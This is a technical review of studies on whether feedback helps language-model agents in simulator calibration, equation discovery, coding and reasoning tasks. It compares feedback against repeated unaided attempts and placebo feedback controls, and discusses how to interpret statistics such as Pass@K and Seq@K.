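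Tirapongprasert and Ho (2026), in *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations*, report a similar advantage with similar caveats. Their agent, based on Claude Sonnet 5, adjusted up to twelve settings to match the clustering of matter in a simulated universe. In 20 experiments with different hidden settings, it needed a median of 8.5 simulations to reach the target error, compared with 17.5 for Bayesian optimisation. The middle 68% of results ranged from 6.0 to 14.1 simulations for the agent and from 14.4 to 24.2 for Bayesian optimisation, so the gap is unlikely to be due to luck.

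But the agent also had the simulator's code, a guide explaining which settings cause which kinds of mismatch, and unlimited use of an approximation that takes little compute for five of the settings. Bayesian optimisation had none of these and began with five random trials. Tirapongprasert and Ho leave removing the aids one at a time to future work, so for now nobody knows how much of the saving came from reading the errors and how much from the guide or the approximation.

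### Ten trials against one guess

Cao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *SimulCost*, had agents choose numerical settings, such as the grid spacing or the time step, for eleven physics simulators, and compared one guess with up to ten trials. A finer grid is more accurate but takes more computing. After each trial, the agent learned whether the result had converged, how much it differed from a finer simulation, and how much computing had been used so far. The difference from the finer simulation measures how accurately the program solves its own equations, so a small difference doesn't mean the simulation matches an experiment.

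The five language models succeeded on 45% to 62% of tasks with one guess and on 66% to 81% with up to ten trials. The gain was largest, averaging 30.5 percentage points, when the required accuracy was highest and a lucky first guess was least likely. With more than 2,000 tasks, noise can't explain a gain of that size.

Success didn't require much skill at interpreting the error, though. For 13 of the 15 settings in the ten-trial tasks, a finer value is always more accurate, so an agent can keep refining the setting until the simulator reports convergence. An automatic scan over about 20 values does much the same, and most of the language models used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computing as the scan. An agent that understood how the error shrinks should have been able to skip values and finish sooner.

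Cao and colleagues also ran Bayesian optimisation on the ten-trial tasks. Its overall success rate was similar to the language models', but varied more between simulators. It tended to try extreme values early to learn about the whole range, and starting with a very fine grid takes a lot of computation. The paper reports that the language models were about twice as efficient as Bayesian optimisation when the required accuracy was low (2.13 against 1.05, where 1 means the same amount of computation as the scan). That is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which no language model matched the scan's efficiency overall, even at low accuracy.

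Using a language model's prior knowledge to set the starting value for a search algorithm raised success by 8.6% but doubled the computation, because the models chose needlessly fine settings to be safe. Examples from earlier simulations improved the agents' first guess but made them less successful over several trials, apparently because the agents stayed close to the values in the examples.

### How much random search explains

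None of these comparisons removes the language model while keeping the rest of the system. Jia, Shah and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*. Bosch etching is a process that cuts deep trenches into silicon, and their simulator of it has eight unknown settings, which control the flow of particles at each stage. The error combines the misses in trench depth and wall angle, and an error of 1 corresponds to being 10% off in depth and 2° off in angle.

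The system generated six candidates in each of ten rounds and kept the best. Some candidates were random changes to the current settings. Others came from a language model given the errors and rules about the physics, or from XGBoost, a statistical model trained on the earlier simulations. All variants started from the same settings, with an error of 5.585.

| Source of candidates | Final error | Share of the full system's improvement |
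|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 1.858 | 72% |
| Random changes and XGBoost | 0.974 | 89% |
| Random changes and language model | 0.772 | 93% |
| All three | 0.400 | 100% |

Random changes alone account for nearly three-quarters of the improvement, so most of the fall in the full system's error is not evidence that the language model helps. Adding the language model still cut the remaining error by more than half, which would be a substantial effect if it held up in repeated runs. But each variant had only one run, all with the same recipe and random seed, and the table gives errors on the data used for fitting.

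Jia and colleagues also ran the full system with four different language models, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The errors on held-out samples were all between 0.334 and 0.401, so the full system seems fairly stable, but random search could vary much more from run to run. The ablation also can't separate the effect of the reported errors from that of the physics rules, because the language model got both. To separate them, a researcher would have to give the model the rules with the errors removed or scrambled.

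### Replacing one number with a pattern of errors

In equation discovery, a single mean squared error can leave out information the agent needs. Suppose two straight-line fits, each to a different set of five measurements, produce these *residuals* (measured minus predicted values).

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit A | 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 2.8 |
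| Fit B | 1 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 2.8 |

The residuals of fit A form a bowl, so the equation probably needs an x² term. Those of fit B alternate in sign, which suggests a rapid oscillation or noise. An agent that receives only the number 2.8 can't tell these cases apart. It also helps to remove one term at a time, refit the constants, and see how much the error grows. If the error barely changes, the term contributes little and the agent can try another in its place.

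Pang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberate Evolution*, argue that existing systems test so many equations, typically about 1,000 per problem, because they rely on a single score. The language model has to work out from that score what is wrong with an equation, what kind of change to make, and what to learn from earlier failures. Their system handles these jobs separately. It analyses the data and the residuals for patterns that suggest, for example, a missing periodic term, and checks whether the physical units are consistent. It chooses between a small edit, a larger change, a combination of two equations and a fresh start, favouring whichever has worked in similar situations. It also keeps written notes on what has succeeded and failed.

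With 40% of the usual number of samples, the system reduced average normalised error by 55% with Llama 3.1 8B and by 37% with Qwen3 4B. That is a large gain, but the comparison changes the diagnosis, the choice of edit and the memory at once, so it doesn't show how much the residuals contributed. Both models are also small, and a stronger one might need less help.

Pang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the saving. If each proposal succeeds independently with probability p, the search needs 1/p proposals on average. Raising p from 0.1% to 0.25% would therefore cut the average from 1,000 proposals to 400. But they assume that the guidance raises p, which is what needs testing.

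*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* reports a better-controlled result on black-box functions, where the same model did much better once it could analyse its history with code. The functions returned only a single loss for each point, so the gain came from better analysis of the same kind of scores, not from residuals.

### Good fits with the wrong settings

In the Bosch study, the held-out results show no sign of overfitting.

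| Recipe | Fitting error, before and after | Held-out error, before and after | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.585 → 0.400 | 5.798 → 0.340 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 5.163 → 0.237 | 5.198 → 0.249 | −0.02 |

The *overstatement* is the fall in the fitting error minus the fall in the held-out error. It is slightly negative for both recipes, so the error fell at least as much on the held-out samples as on the fitting samples. Each recipe had only eight held-out samples, made with the same recipe as the fitting samples, so this is not a test on a new process. The result also depended on having enough data. When Jia and colleagues fitted the first recipe with six samples, the held-out error averaged 1.461 over three splits. It fell to 0.375 with ten samples and 0.317 with fourteen.

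Predicting outside the range of the data is harder, and the synthetic rubber is an unusually good test of this because its true stresses can be calculated for any deformation. Tacke and colleagues trained the models on three kinds of loading, then tested them both between these and well beyond them. Far outside the training range, the expert-designed model made noticeable errors of under 5%, while the agents' models were not noticeably less accurate than before. These agents' models were the most accurate of ten runs that also passed the physics checks, so the test is better evidence about the best models than about typical ones.

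An agent can predict accurately outside the range without having found the true equation. For synthetic rubber, the selected Opus model has two layers of 24 and 12 neurons, and the selected Kimi model has two layers of 256 neurons each. Both predict the material's behavior almost perfectly, though their internal formulas are very different.

The same is true of simulator settings. In the cosmology experiment, different combinations of settings can produce almost the same clustering of matter. The agent typically changed only two to five of the twelve settings, and in some successful runs certain settings ended up farther from their true values than they started. Noise could also end the search early, because each simulation used a new random seed and the search stopped the first time the error fell below the threshold.

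The cancer model has ten unknown settings but only eight target values, so even a perfect fit couldn't be expected to identify all ten. In the first logged run, the probabilities for four neighbouring age groups were 0.287, 0.321, 0.295 and 0.310, a zigzag with no obvious medical explanation. In the second, the probabilities were not allowed to rise with age, and they declined smoothly from 0.307 to 0.298. The second run's settings are medically more plausible, but its largest miss was 4.7%, compared with 0.5% in the first.

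## Feedback compared with the same number of unaided attempts

In the Bosch etching experiment, random changes alone produced most of the improvement. Similarly, when a loop gives a model feedback and several tries at each task, the extra tries alone may account for some of the tasks it solves. To find out how many, a researcher needs a *repeated-attempt baseline*, in which the same model gets the same number of tries without the feedback.

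There is more than one way to withhold feedback. The model may start over each time or see its last attempt, and it may or may not be told when it has succeeded. These differences explain several results that otherwise seem to conflict.

### Pass@K and Seq@K

*Pass@K* is the usual measure of unaided attempts. It is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in K independent tries, all from the same prompt. If the model solves task i with probability pᵢ on each try, then over N tasks

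Pass@K = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ].

Yen and colleagues introduced *Seq@K*, which also counts a task as solved if any of K attempts passes. The difference is that the model receives feedback after each failure, and its next prompt contains the earlier attempts and the feedback on them. If qᵢₜ is the probability that attempt t passes when all the earlier ones have failed, then

Seq@K = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − qᵢ₁) × (1 − qᵢ₂) × … × (1 − qᵢₖ)].

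The first attempt comes before any feedback, so qᵢ₁ is essentially pᵢ. Feedback helps if it raises the later probabilities above pᵢ. But a model that sees its failed attempt may repeat it, which lowers those probabilities. On two sets of coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised attempts were exact copies of the previous attempt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never submitted a copy.

Pass@K depends on how difficulty varies between tasks. An agent that solves each task with probability 0.3 per attempt has a Pass@5 of 0.83. An agent that solves half the tasks with probability 0.6 per attempt and never solves the other half also has a Pass@1 of 0.3, but its Pass@5 is only (1 − 0.4⁵)/2 = 0.49. Researchers therefore can't calculate the unaided baseline from the average first-attempt score and have to run it on the tasks themselves.

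### Thirteen models as students and teachers

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, from June 2026, compared feedback with retrying in thirteen open-weight models from the Gemma 4, Llama 3, Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS families, ranging from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. A *student* model attempted a task and an automatic checker marked the answer. If it was wrong, a *teacher* model, instructed not to reveal the final answer, read the attempt and pointed out the most important mistake. The student had up to ten attempts and stopped at the first correct one.

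Every model served as a teacher for every student, including itself, which made 169 pairs for each of four task sets. The task sets were 512 olympiad-level mathematics problems (Omni-MATH), 512 programming problems (Codeforces), 300 language puzzles (Linguini) and 400 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids (ARC-AGI-1).

In *self-refinement*, the student received its previous attempt and a request for a corrected solution, but no advice. In *self-feedback*, the student was also the teacher. The table shows the rise in the share of tasks solved between the first and tenth attempts, in percentage points, averaged over the students. For each student, the last column uses the teacher that led to the highest final score.

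| Tasks | Self-refinement | Self-feedback | Average over all teachers | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | +20.7 | +24.7 | +28.3 | +36.9 |
| Codeforces | +17.8 | +23.8 | +27.2 | +35.1 |
| Linguini | +7.6 | +9.1 | +10.7 | +17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | +11.6 | +17.1 | +17.8 | +23.1 |

Self-refinement alone produced about half the gain students made with their best teacher. Self-feedback added 1.5 to 6.0 points on average to the self-refinement gain, but its effect varied widely between models. On Omni-MATH, seven students gained more with their own feedback than without it, and six gained less. Qwen3.5-9B gained 53.1 points with self-feedback and 24.6 without, while GPT-OSS-120B gained 6.6 with it and 14.3 without.

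Some of the largest gains may have little to do with mathematics. Qwen3.5-27B solved about 13% of the Omni-MATH problems on its first attempt and 72.5% by its tenth. The much smaller Gemma 4 E4B solved about 45% on its first attempt, so many of Qwen's first answers may have been in the wrong format or have run into the length limit. According to the paper, a very large jump on the second attempt can be a sign of formatting trouble.

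The ARC-AGI-1 results also contain an unexplained mismatch. Gemma 4 31B solved 10.5% of the puzzles on its first attempt in the self-refinement condition and 53.3% in the self-feedback condition, although it had not yet received feedback in either. Without this model, the difference in final accuracy between the two conditions shrinks from 8.7 points to about 5. The mismatch affects the gains in the table less because each gain is measured from the first attempt in the same condition.

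The best-teacher column is biased upwards by the winner's curse, because the researchers chose each student's best teacher using the same scores they then reported. If all thirteen teachers were equally good and the errors in their scores were independent, the best score would be about 1.67 standard errors too high on average, or 3 to 4 points with this many tasks. The real bias is probably smaller, since every teacher faced the same tasks. The best teachers beat self-refinement by 10 to 17 points, so this bias can't explain the whole difference. The average over all teachers, which doesn't involve choosing a winner, is still 3 to 9 points above self-refinement.

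On Codeforces and ARC-AGI-1, however, the teachers received test results or a description of how the student's grid differed from the hidden answer, and students in the self-refinement condition received neither. Omni-MATH and Linguini are cleaner comparisons because the teacher had no information that the student lacked. The average teacher added 7.6 points on Omni-MATH and 3.1 on Linguini.

Gains depended much more on the student than on the teacher. The choice of student alone accounted for 80% to 96% of the variation in gains between pairs, while the choice of teacher alone accounted for 1% to 13%. The paper concludes that the ability to act on feedback is a central bottleneck. But each student's gain includes what it would have gained by retrying alone. On Omni-MATH, this self-refinement gain ranged from 7.4 points for the smallest Llama model to 49.6 for Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers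 would have to subtract it to measure how well students use feedback.

The choice of teacher still matters for each student. On average, a student's final accuracy was 9 to 16 points higher with its best teacher than with its worst, depending on the task set. The best teacher was often not the best problem-solver. Gemma 4 26B was the best Omni-MATH teacher for ten of the thirteen students, although it solved fewer than half as many problems as GPT-OSS-120B on the first attempt.

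### Stopping at a correct answer is feedback

Self-refinement in this experiment got some help from the checker, which ended each run at the first correct answer. Any request to try again therefore meant the last answer was wrong, and stopping prevented students from spoiling a correct answer by revising it. The comparison between conditions is still fair in this respect, because all of them had the same checker. But a model reviewing its own work without a checker could not be expected to gain 20.7 points.

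*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models without this help. Its 1,000 problems come from eleven fields, and each has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. An answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them. In the self-refinement setting, a model had up to five turns and decided when to stop. Each turn's score was for the current answer, not the best so far. Across the models in the main results, scores changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points from the first turn to the fifth. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished highest, going from 29.5% to 31.3%.

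The flat scores are compatible with the large gains on Omni-MATH. If a model has the same chance of being right in every round, its current-answer score stays flat on average while its best-so-far score rises. A checker that stops the attempts at the first success preserves that gain.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much it helps a model's search to be told whether each answer is correct. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI resubmit answers up to 999 times. In one condition, the model was told only that its answer had been saved, and it continued until it used up its tokens or kept repeating itself. In the other, it was told whether each answer was correct and stopped at the first success. (On HealthBench, it received a score instead.) The table shows the models'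 average gain over their first submission, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Without a verdict | With a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | +9.3 | +25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | +12.7 | +16.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | +12.7 | +15.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +8.4 | +12.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | +5.3 | +7.5 |

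The verdict made a clear difference on Humanity's Last Exam, and models couldn't have benefited by eliminating options, because the researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions. Without a verdict, 98% of runs on that benchmark ended because the model kept giving the same answer. The effect on SWE-Bench Pro was smaller but statistically significant. On the other three benchmarks, the effect on eventual success was not significant, though one of them, FrontierMath, had only twelve tasks.

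Both columns credit the model's best submission, even if a model without a verdict later replaced it with a worse one. The table therefore leaves out much of the verdict's practical value, which is knowing which answer to keep. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the no-verdict condition, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models tended to keep a correct solution once they found one.

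### Why later rounds look less productive

Stopping at success also changes which tasks remain. Suppose an agent has 1,000 tasks and solves each of 500 with probability 0.6, but can never solve the other 500.

| Round | Tasks remaining | Solved in this round | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| 2 | 700 | 120 | 17% |
| 3 | 580 | 48 | 8% |
| 4 | 532 | 19 | 4% |

The agent is just as good in round 4 as in round 1. Its success rate falls only because it has already solved most of the tasks it can solve. Over ten attempts, it would make 60% of its total gain on the second attempt, compared with 31% for the agent that solves every task with probability 0.3. Those two figures span almost the whole range of second-attempt shares in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, so differences in how difficulty is spread across tasks could produce nearly all of that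 range without any learning.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ran into this problem in an experiment on 55 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each had four rounds to fix a bug, and the researchers repeated every combination of model, bug and feedback condition five times. In the *independent* condition, the agent saw nothing from earlier rounds. In the *blind* condition, it saw its previous patch (its proposed change to the code). In the *diagnostic* condition, it also learned which target tests still failed.

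Sonnet's best score so far rose by an average of 15.6 points in the first revision, then 6.8 and 2.9 in the next two. Haiku's rose by 9.7, 3.6 and 3.3. But the loop stopped calling the model once a bug counted as fixed, and those runs were included in the later averages as zeros. Sonnet still had room to improve in 113 of 275 runs at the first revision but in only 49 at the last, and the remaining bugs were harder. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say this could account for part of the decline. They propose running every round on a fixed set of tasks, even after a success, but have not done so.

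The experiment found no detectable difference between the three kinds of feedback (p = 0.61). Sonnet fixed 85% to 89% of the bugs in every condition and Haiku 44% to 49%, where a fix meant passing at least 60% of the tests. But the comparison had only 11% power, so it would miss a real effect of the assumed size about eight times in nine. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues estimate that 80% power would take seven to nine times as many tasks, or roughly 385 to 495, which is more than the 300 in SWE-bench Lite. The result is therefore almost no evidence either way about whether test results help.

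A faulty scorer can distort results more than a small sample can. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran their first scorer on patches known to be correct, 23 of the original 50 tasks failed. They traced the failures to the scorer, fixed the main causes and rebuilt the task set before running the experiment. With the original scorer, the diagnostic condition would have reported failures in correct code.

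### When the feedback contains part of the answer

Feedback had a much larger effect in Yen and colleagues' experiments on HumanEval Pro, a set of short programming tasks. They gave four models five attempts at each of 40 tasks and repeated this three times.

| Model | Independent attempts (Pass@5) | Told only that the code failed (Seq@5) | Shown failed tests (Seq@5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
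| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

The gap between the best and worst model grew from 10.8 points with independent attempts to 51.7 with test details, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from last place to second. The 95% interval for this increase is 12.5 to 52.5 points, so the gap probably did grow, but by how much is very uncertain. On a similar benchmark, MBPP Pro, the gap grew from 18.5 to 31.1 points, but the interval for that increase includes zero.

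Pass@5 was therefore a poor guide to which model would do well with feedback. Yen and colleagues simulated a developer who picks one of the four models based on results from ten tasks, then uses it with test feedback on other tasks. On HumanEval Pro, the model picked using Pass@5 solved 70.8% of the new tasks on average, while the one picked using Seq@3 solved 96.8%.

The test details in the feedback revealed some of the outputs required to pass. Each message showed up to two failed tests with their expected outputs, and the same tests decided whether the next attempt passed. Over four rounds, a model could see as many as eight expected outputs. The prompt told models not to write code for those particular cases, but no held-out tests checked whether they did. Test details can also supply requirements missing from the task. Yen and colleagues removed 15 of the original 100 coding tasks because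 the tests called a function that the prompt never named, and they note that other defects may remain.

The verdict-only column avoids this problem, since the message contains nothing from the tests. Sonnet still gained 26 points over independent attempts, so it evidently could use the information that its code had failed. The other three models gained between 0 and 8 points.

The results on DKR, a set of tasks that require specialist knowledge, depend even more on what the feedback contains. One task is to review a podcast package against 18 ethics and safety requirements. In five independent attempts, no model solved more than 14% of the tasks. With written critiques from a critic shown the grading rubric, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50%, up from 7%.

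To find out how much the rubric mattered, Yen and colleagues counted the requirements that a model's first attempt failed and its best later attempt met.

| What the model received | Failed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| Only the news that it had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model without the rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model with the rubric | 73.8% |

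Critiques were no better than independent attempts unless the critic knew the grading criteria. The rise from 14% to 50% therefore shows that models can use information about what the grader wants. This is useful when a client can say what is missing from a draft, but it doesn't mean an agent could make the same improvement alone.

On AdvancedIF, which tests how well models follow complicated instructions, the feedback included the verdict on every rubric item. Sonnet 4.6 rose from last of seven models, at 50%, to joint first, at 100%. The new ranking means little, though, because all seven models finished within two of the 30 tasks of one another. Feedback this explicit made the models hard to tell apart, whereas feedback with test details on HumanEval Pro made them easier to distinguish.

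Lee and colleagues also tested a guided setting, where feedback listed the checklist items the last answer had failed. Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 18.7% to 98.4% in five turns, while the small Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 1.4% to 30.1%. When the feedback covered only half the checklist, models fixed the items they were given but struggled with the rest.

In another test, Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist without marking the failed items. Its score rose from 29.5% to 70.7% after one revision and to 75.8% by the fifth turn, compared with 31.3% when it had no checklist. But the model wrote its first answer before seeing the checklist, so the gain may come mostly from a better description of the task. Huang and colleagues found the same flaw in one of the *Self-Refine* tasks. A fairer baseline would include the checklist in the first prompt and give the model the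 same number of unaided attempts.

A teacher that knows the answer can also reveal it through hints. In a smaller experiment with the Gemma 4 models, *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* reports that giving teachers the correct answer raised final accuracy from 19.5% to 46.3% on Linguini, but only from 36.2% to 40.8% on ARC-AGI-1. A language-model judge checked the Omni-MATH and Linguini messages sent to one student and flagged no more than 5% as leaks. But the judge looked for single messages that made the problem trivial, so it could have missed hints that narrowed down the answer over several rounds.

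### Good feedback that models fail to use

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model, usually GPT-4.1 mini, explain what was wrong with an attempt. This model was given the correct answer and, where available, a full worked solution, and a filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. Models such as Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had up to ten attempts at each task, across nine sets of tasks. Their accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues calculated for a model that used all the good feedback.

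Detailed feedback was still much better than telling the model only that its answer was wrong. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Maverick reached 73.3% with explanations and about 47% without them, a difference of eight problems out of 30. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it reached 96.5% with explanations and about 86% without them.

GPQA questions have four options, so an agent that never repeated a rejected option would score 100% by its fourth attempt. Maverick scored 86% after ten attempts, so it kept repeating answers that had already been marked wrong. Jiang and colleagues saw the same repetition on other multiple-choice tests, where models often stuck to one or two options. The Llama models ran at temperature 0, which always selects the most probable next word, and this probably encouraged repetition. When the researchers raised the temperature, sampled 25 answers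 and discarded those already rejected, accuracy improved but stayed below the target.

Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to resistance to feedback. An automatic classifier put 63% to 100% of the Claude models' unsolved problems in that category, depending on the task set, and human annotators agreed with it on 96% of a sample. But the category includes both models that ignore good feedback and models that understand it but can't apply it. No model scored above 20% on an artificial multiplication task that applied hexadecimal rules to ordinary numbers, and lack of skill seems at least as likely an explanation as ignoring the feedback.

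The near-perfect scores in *RefineBench* do not necessarily conflict with this. Lee and colleagues drew most of their checklists from reference answers, so a failed item could contain part of the solution, whereas Jiang and colleagues masked the final answer.

### Whether newer models gain less from trying again

McFadyen and colleagues also looked at whether the value of resubmission changes across model generations, using six models that date from May 2025 to March 2026. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every newer model gains more than every older one and −1 if every newer model gains less.

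| Benchmark | Without a verdict | With a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | −0.47 | −0.07 |
| TerminalBench | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| FrontierMath | −0.28 | +0.20 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| HealthBench | +0.33 | +0.20 |

Newer models tended to gain less on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, and somewhat more on HealthBench. But with only six models, a correlation at least as strong as −0.47 in either direction would occur by chance about 27% of the time, and McFadyen and colleagues present the figures as descriptive only. A smaller gain also doesn't mean a model is worse at revising, because newer models solved more tasks on their first submission, and a model that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points.

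The trend was more consistent when they compared one long run with ten shorter, independent runs that together used the same number of tokens. Matching tokens is stricter than matching attempts, because later attempts in a loop have longer prompts and a teacher's messages also take computation. On average, the ten short runs solved more than the long run on all five benchmarks. The difference was 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 28 on HealthBench, and 3 to 6 on the other three.

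On every benchmark, newer models had less of an advantage from starting afresh, with correlations from −0.33 to −0.73. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run than with fresh attempts, although twelve tasks are too few for a firm conclusion. If the trend holds, long revision loops will beat independent attempts more easily, even without better feedback.

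## Replacing the feedback with a placebo

Feedback adds more than advice to a run. It makes the prompt longer, often brings in the earlier attempts, and implies with every message that something was wrong. A control that leaves the feedback out removes all of this along with the advice, so it can't show which part mattered.

Medical trials handle a similar problem by giving the control group a pill with no active ingredient. In a revision loop, *placebo feedback* is a message with the form of real feedback but without its task-specific information. If "plain" is the score after the same number of attempts without feedback, the total effect of feedback splits into two parts:

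real − plain = (placebo − plain) + (real − placebo)

Placebo minus plain is the effect of the longer prompt, the history and the request to revise. Real minus placebo is the effect of whatever information the placebo removed. These effects can have opposite signs, so a total effect (real minus plain) near zero doesn't mean the information was useless.

### A placebo for generated tests

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, applied this design to a task in which a model writes tests for computer programs. The model reads a programming problem and proposes up to three test inputs at a time. A good input makes faulty programs give a wrong answer. The faulty programs were real incorrect solutions from programming contests.

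With real feedback, the model worked for three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, it saw its earlier inputs, code names for the faulty programs each input had caught, and code names for the programs still uncaught, but never the programs themselves. The placebo kept the same template, number of rounds, history length and number of programs caught, but shuffled the code names among the inputs, so the model could no longer tell which input had caught which program. The plain condition used three independent calls.

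For each task, Liang and colleagues used half of the faulty programs to provide feedback and choose which three tests to keep. They used the other half to compute the held-out score, the share of those programs that the kept tests caught. They then swapped the two halves. They also ran every kept input on three accepted solutions and threw out the test if the answers differed, because an invalid input can make a program look faulty without revealing a real bug. In a separate experiment on the first set of tasks, mechanical changes to the model's inputs seemed to raise the score by about 12 points when only one accepted solution was used to judge the tests, but by only about 2 points after this check.

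| Tasks | Model | Plain | Placebo | Real | Placebo − plain | Real − placebo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set (114) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 23.6% | 17.4% | 17.5% | −6.2 | +0.13 (−1.56 to 1.80) |
| First set (114) | Qwen3.5-9B | 21.2% | 24.4% | 23.9% | +3.2 | −0.50 (−2.13 to 1.08) |
| Second set (138) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.4% | 31.0% | 33.0% | −11.4 | +1.99 (0.08 to 3.88) |
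| Second set (138) | Qwen3.5-9B | 49.9% | 54.4% | 54.7% | +4.5 | +0.28 (−1.41 to 2.03) |

Shuffled feedback changed scores almost exactly as much as real feedback, which lowered Qwen2.5's by 6 to 9 points and raised Qwen3.5's by 3 to 5. Without the placebo, it would have been natural to attribute these changes to the content of the feedback. Qwen2.5 apparently handled the format of the longer prompt poorly. On the first set, the scoring program could read only about a quarter of its answers in the later rounds, with either kind of feedback, compared with about 80% of Qwen3.5's.

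Only the 1.99-point gain on the second set has an interval that excludes zero. If the real feedback had no effect, at least one of four independent intervals would exclude zero about 19% of the time. Liang and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference under 2 points would be too small to matter. By that rule, both results on the second set are inconclusive, because neither interval lies entirely above 2 points or between −2 and 2.

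Real feedback also gave Qwen2.5 slightly more usable inputs than the placebo did. When the researchers compared equal numbers of usable inputs, the 1.99-point gain from real feedback became a 0.30-point loss, with an interval that included zero. But this adjustment could hide a real benefit if the information in the feedback helps by making more inputs usable.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they devised the placebo after seeing how real feedback had performed on the first set, so they treat that comparison as a diagnostic rather than a confirmation. They also acknowledge that they had planned to require 20 faulty programs per task for the second set, but lowered the number to 18 because they found too few suitable tasks. They made this change before generating any answers.

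The placebo was also a demanding comparison because it still included the number of programs the model had caught. Any benefit from information about overall progress therefore counts towards placebo minus plain. The real feedback contained little more, since its code names could reveal which of the model's inputs had worked well but not what was wrong with the programs it had missed.

### When the prompt contains the failed attempt

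In code repair, *Falsification, Not Exposure* reports a clearer effect of the information in the feedback. The experiment covered 290 cases in which a model with at most 1.5 billion parameters had failed a programming task eight times. The model then got four more attempts under several conditions. A case counted as solved only if an attempt also passed tests that never appeared in the prompt, so copying the expected outputs was not enough.

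| What the prompt contained | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| The task only | 26 |
| The task and the failed code | 8 |
| The task, the failed code and generic advice (placebo) | 11 |
| The task, the failed code and up to six failed tests | 26 |

Here placebo minus plain is −15 and real minus placebo is +15, so the total is zero. Seeing its failed code hurt the model, and adding the failed tests helped only enough to undo that harm. A user of these models would have done just as well by discarding the code and starting over. Adding only a sentence saying the solution had failed made no clear difference, so the harm more likely came from the code itself or from the longer prompt.

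The difference between real and placebo feedback in this sample is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). However, the difference was reversed in a separate sample of 60 cases, and the generic advice used as the placebo did not match the real test results in length or vocabulary.

Failed code may do harm because models copy what is in their prompt. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this on six small models that issue commands to office software, such as one to look up a contact. He made each wrong command by altering a correct one, for example by leaving out a required detail. He then measured how likely a model was to write the wrong command before and after it appeared in the prompt with its error message.

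Seeing a command fail made the models more likely to repeat it. Among four candidate commands, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most likely next word, they reproduced the failed command exactly in 19% of cases, up from none before the failure.

To separate the effect of the command from that of the error message, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral "Call recorded." The command's presence accounted for 83% of the increase. The error message slightly encouraged repetition for office commands and slightly discouraged it for program repair. Longer and more helpful error messages made no measurable difference, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed commands.

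Gumaan used a placebo to test whether any failure in the prompt makes every plausible command more likely. The placebo prompt recorded the failure of a different wrong command. In the two models tested, the original command's log-probability was 13.7 nats lower with the placebo than with its own failure in the prompt. (One nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.) The full increase from recording its own failure was about 19 nats in these models, so most of it depended on the prompt containing that particular command.

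This placebo is conservative because both wrong commands were altered versions of the same correct one and shared most of their text. A model copying from the placebo would therefore be more likely to write the original failed command too, which shrinks the measured difference. The failure of an unrelated command would be a cleaner control.

Repetition was only part of what held these models back. In a test with one model and 24 tasks, blocking repeats cut the share of failed commands that were exact repeats from 31% to 8%, but the model solved 42% of the tasks either way. Deleting each failure from the prompt raised the share to 80%, because a model that always picks the most likely next word gives the same answer to the same prompt. The fresh starts in *Falsification, Not Exposure* avoided this problem because the models sampled their words at random. Gumaan's models were also tiny, with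 at most 1.7 billion parameters, and within each family the larger ones repeated themselves less.

### Constant and random messages

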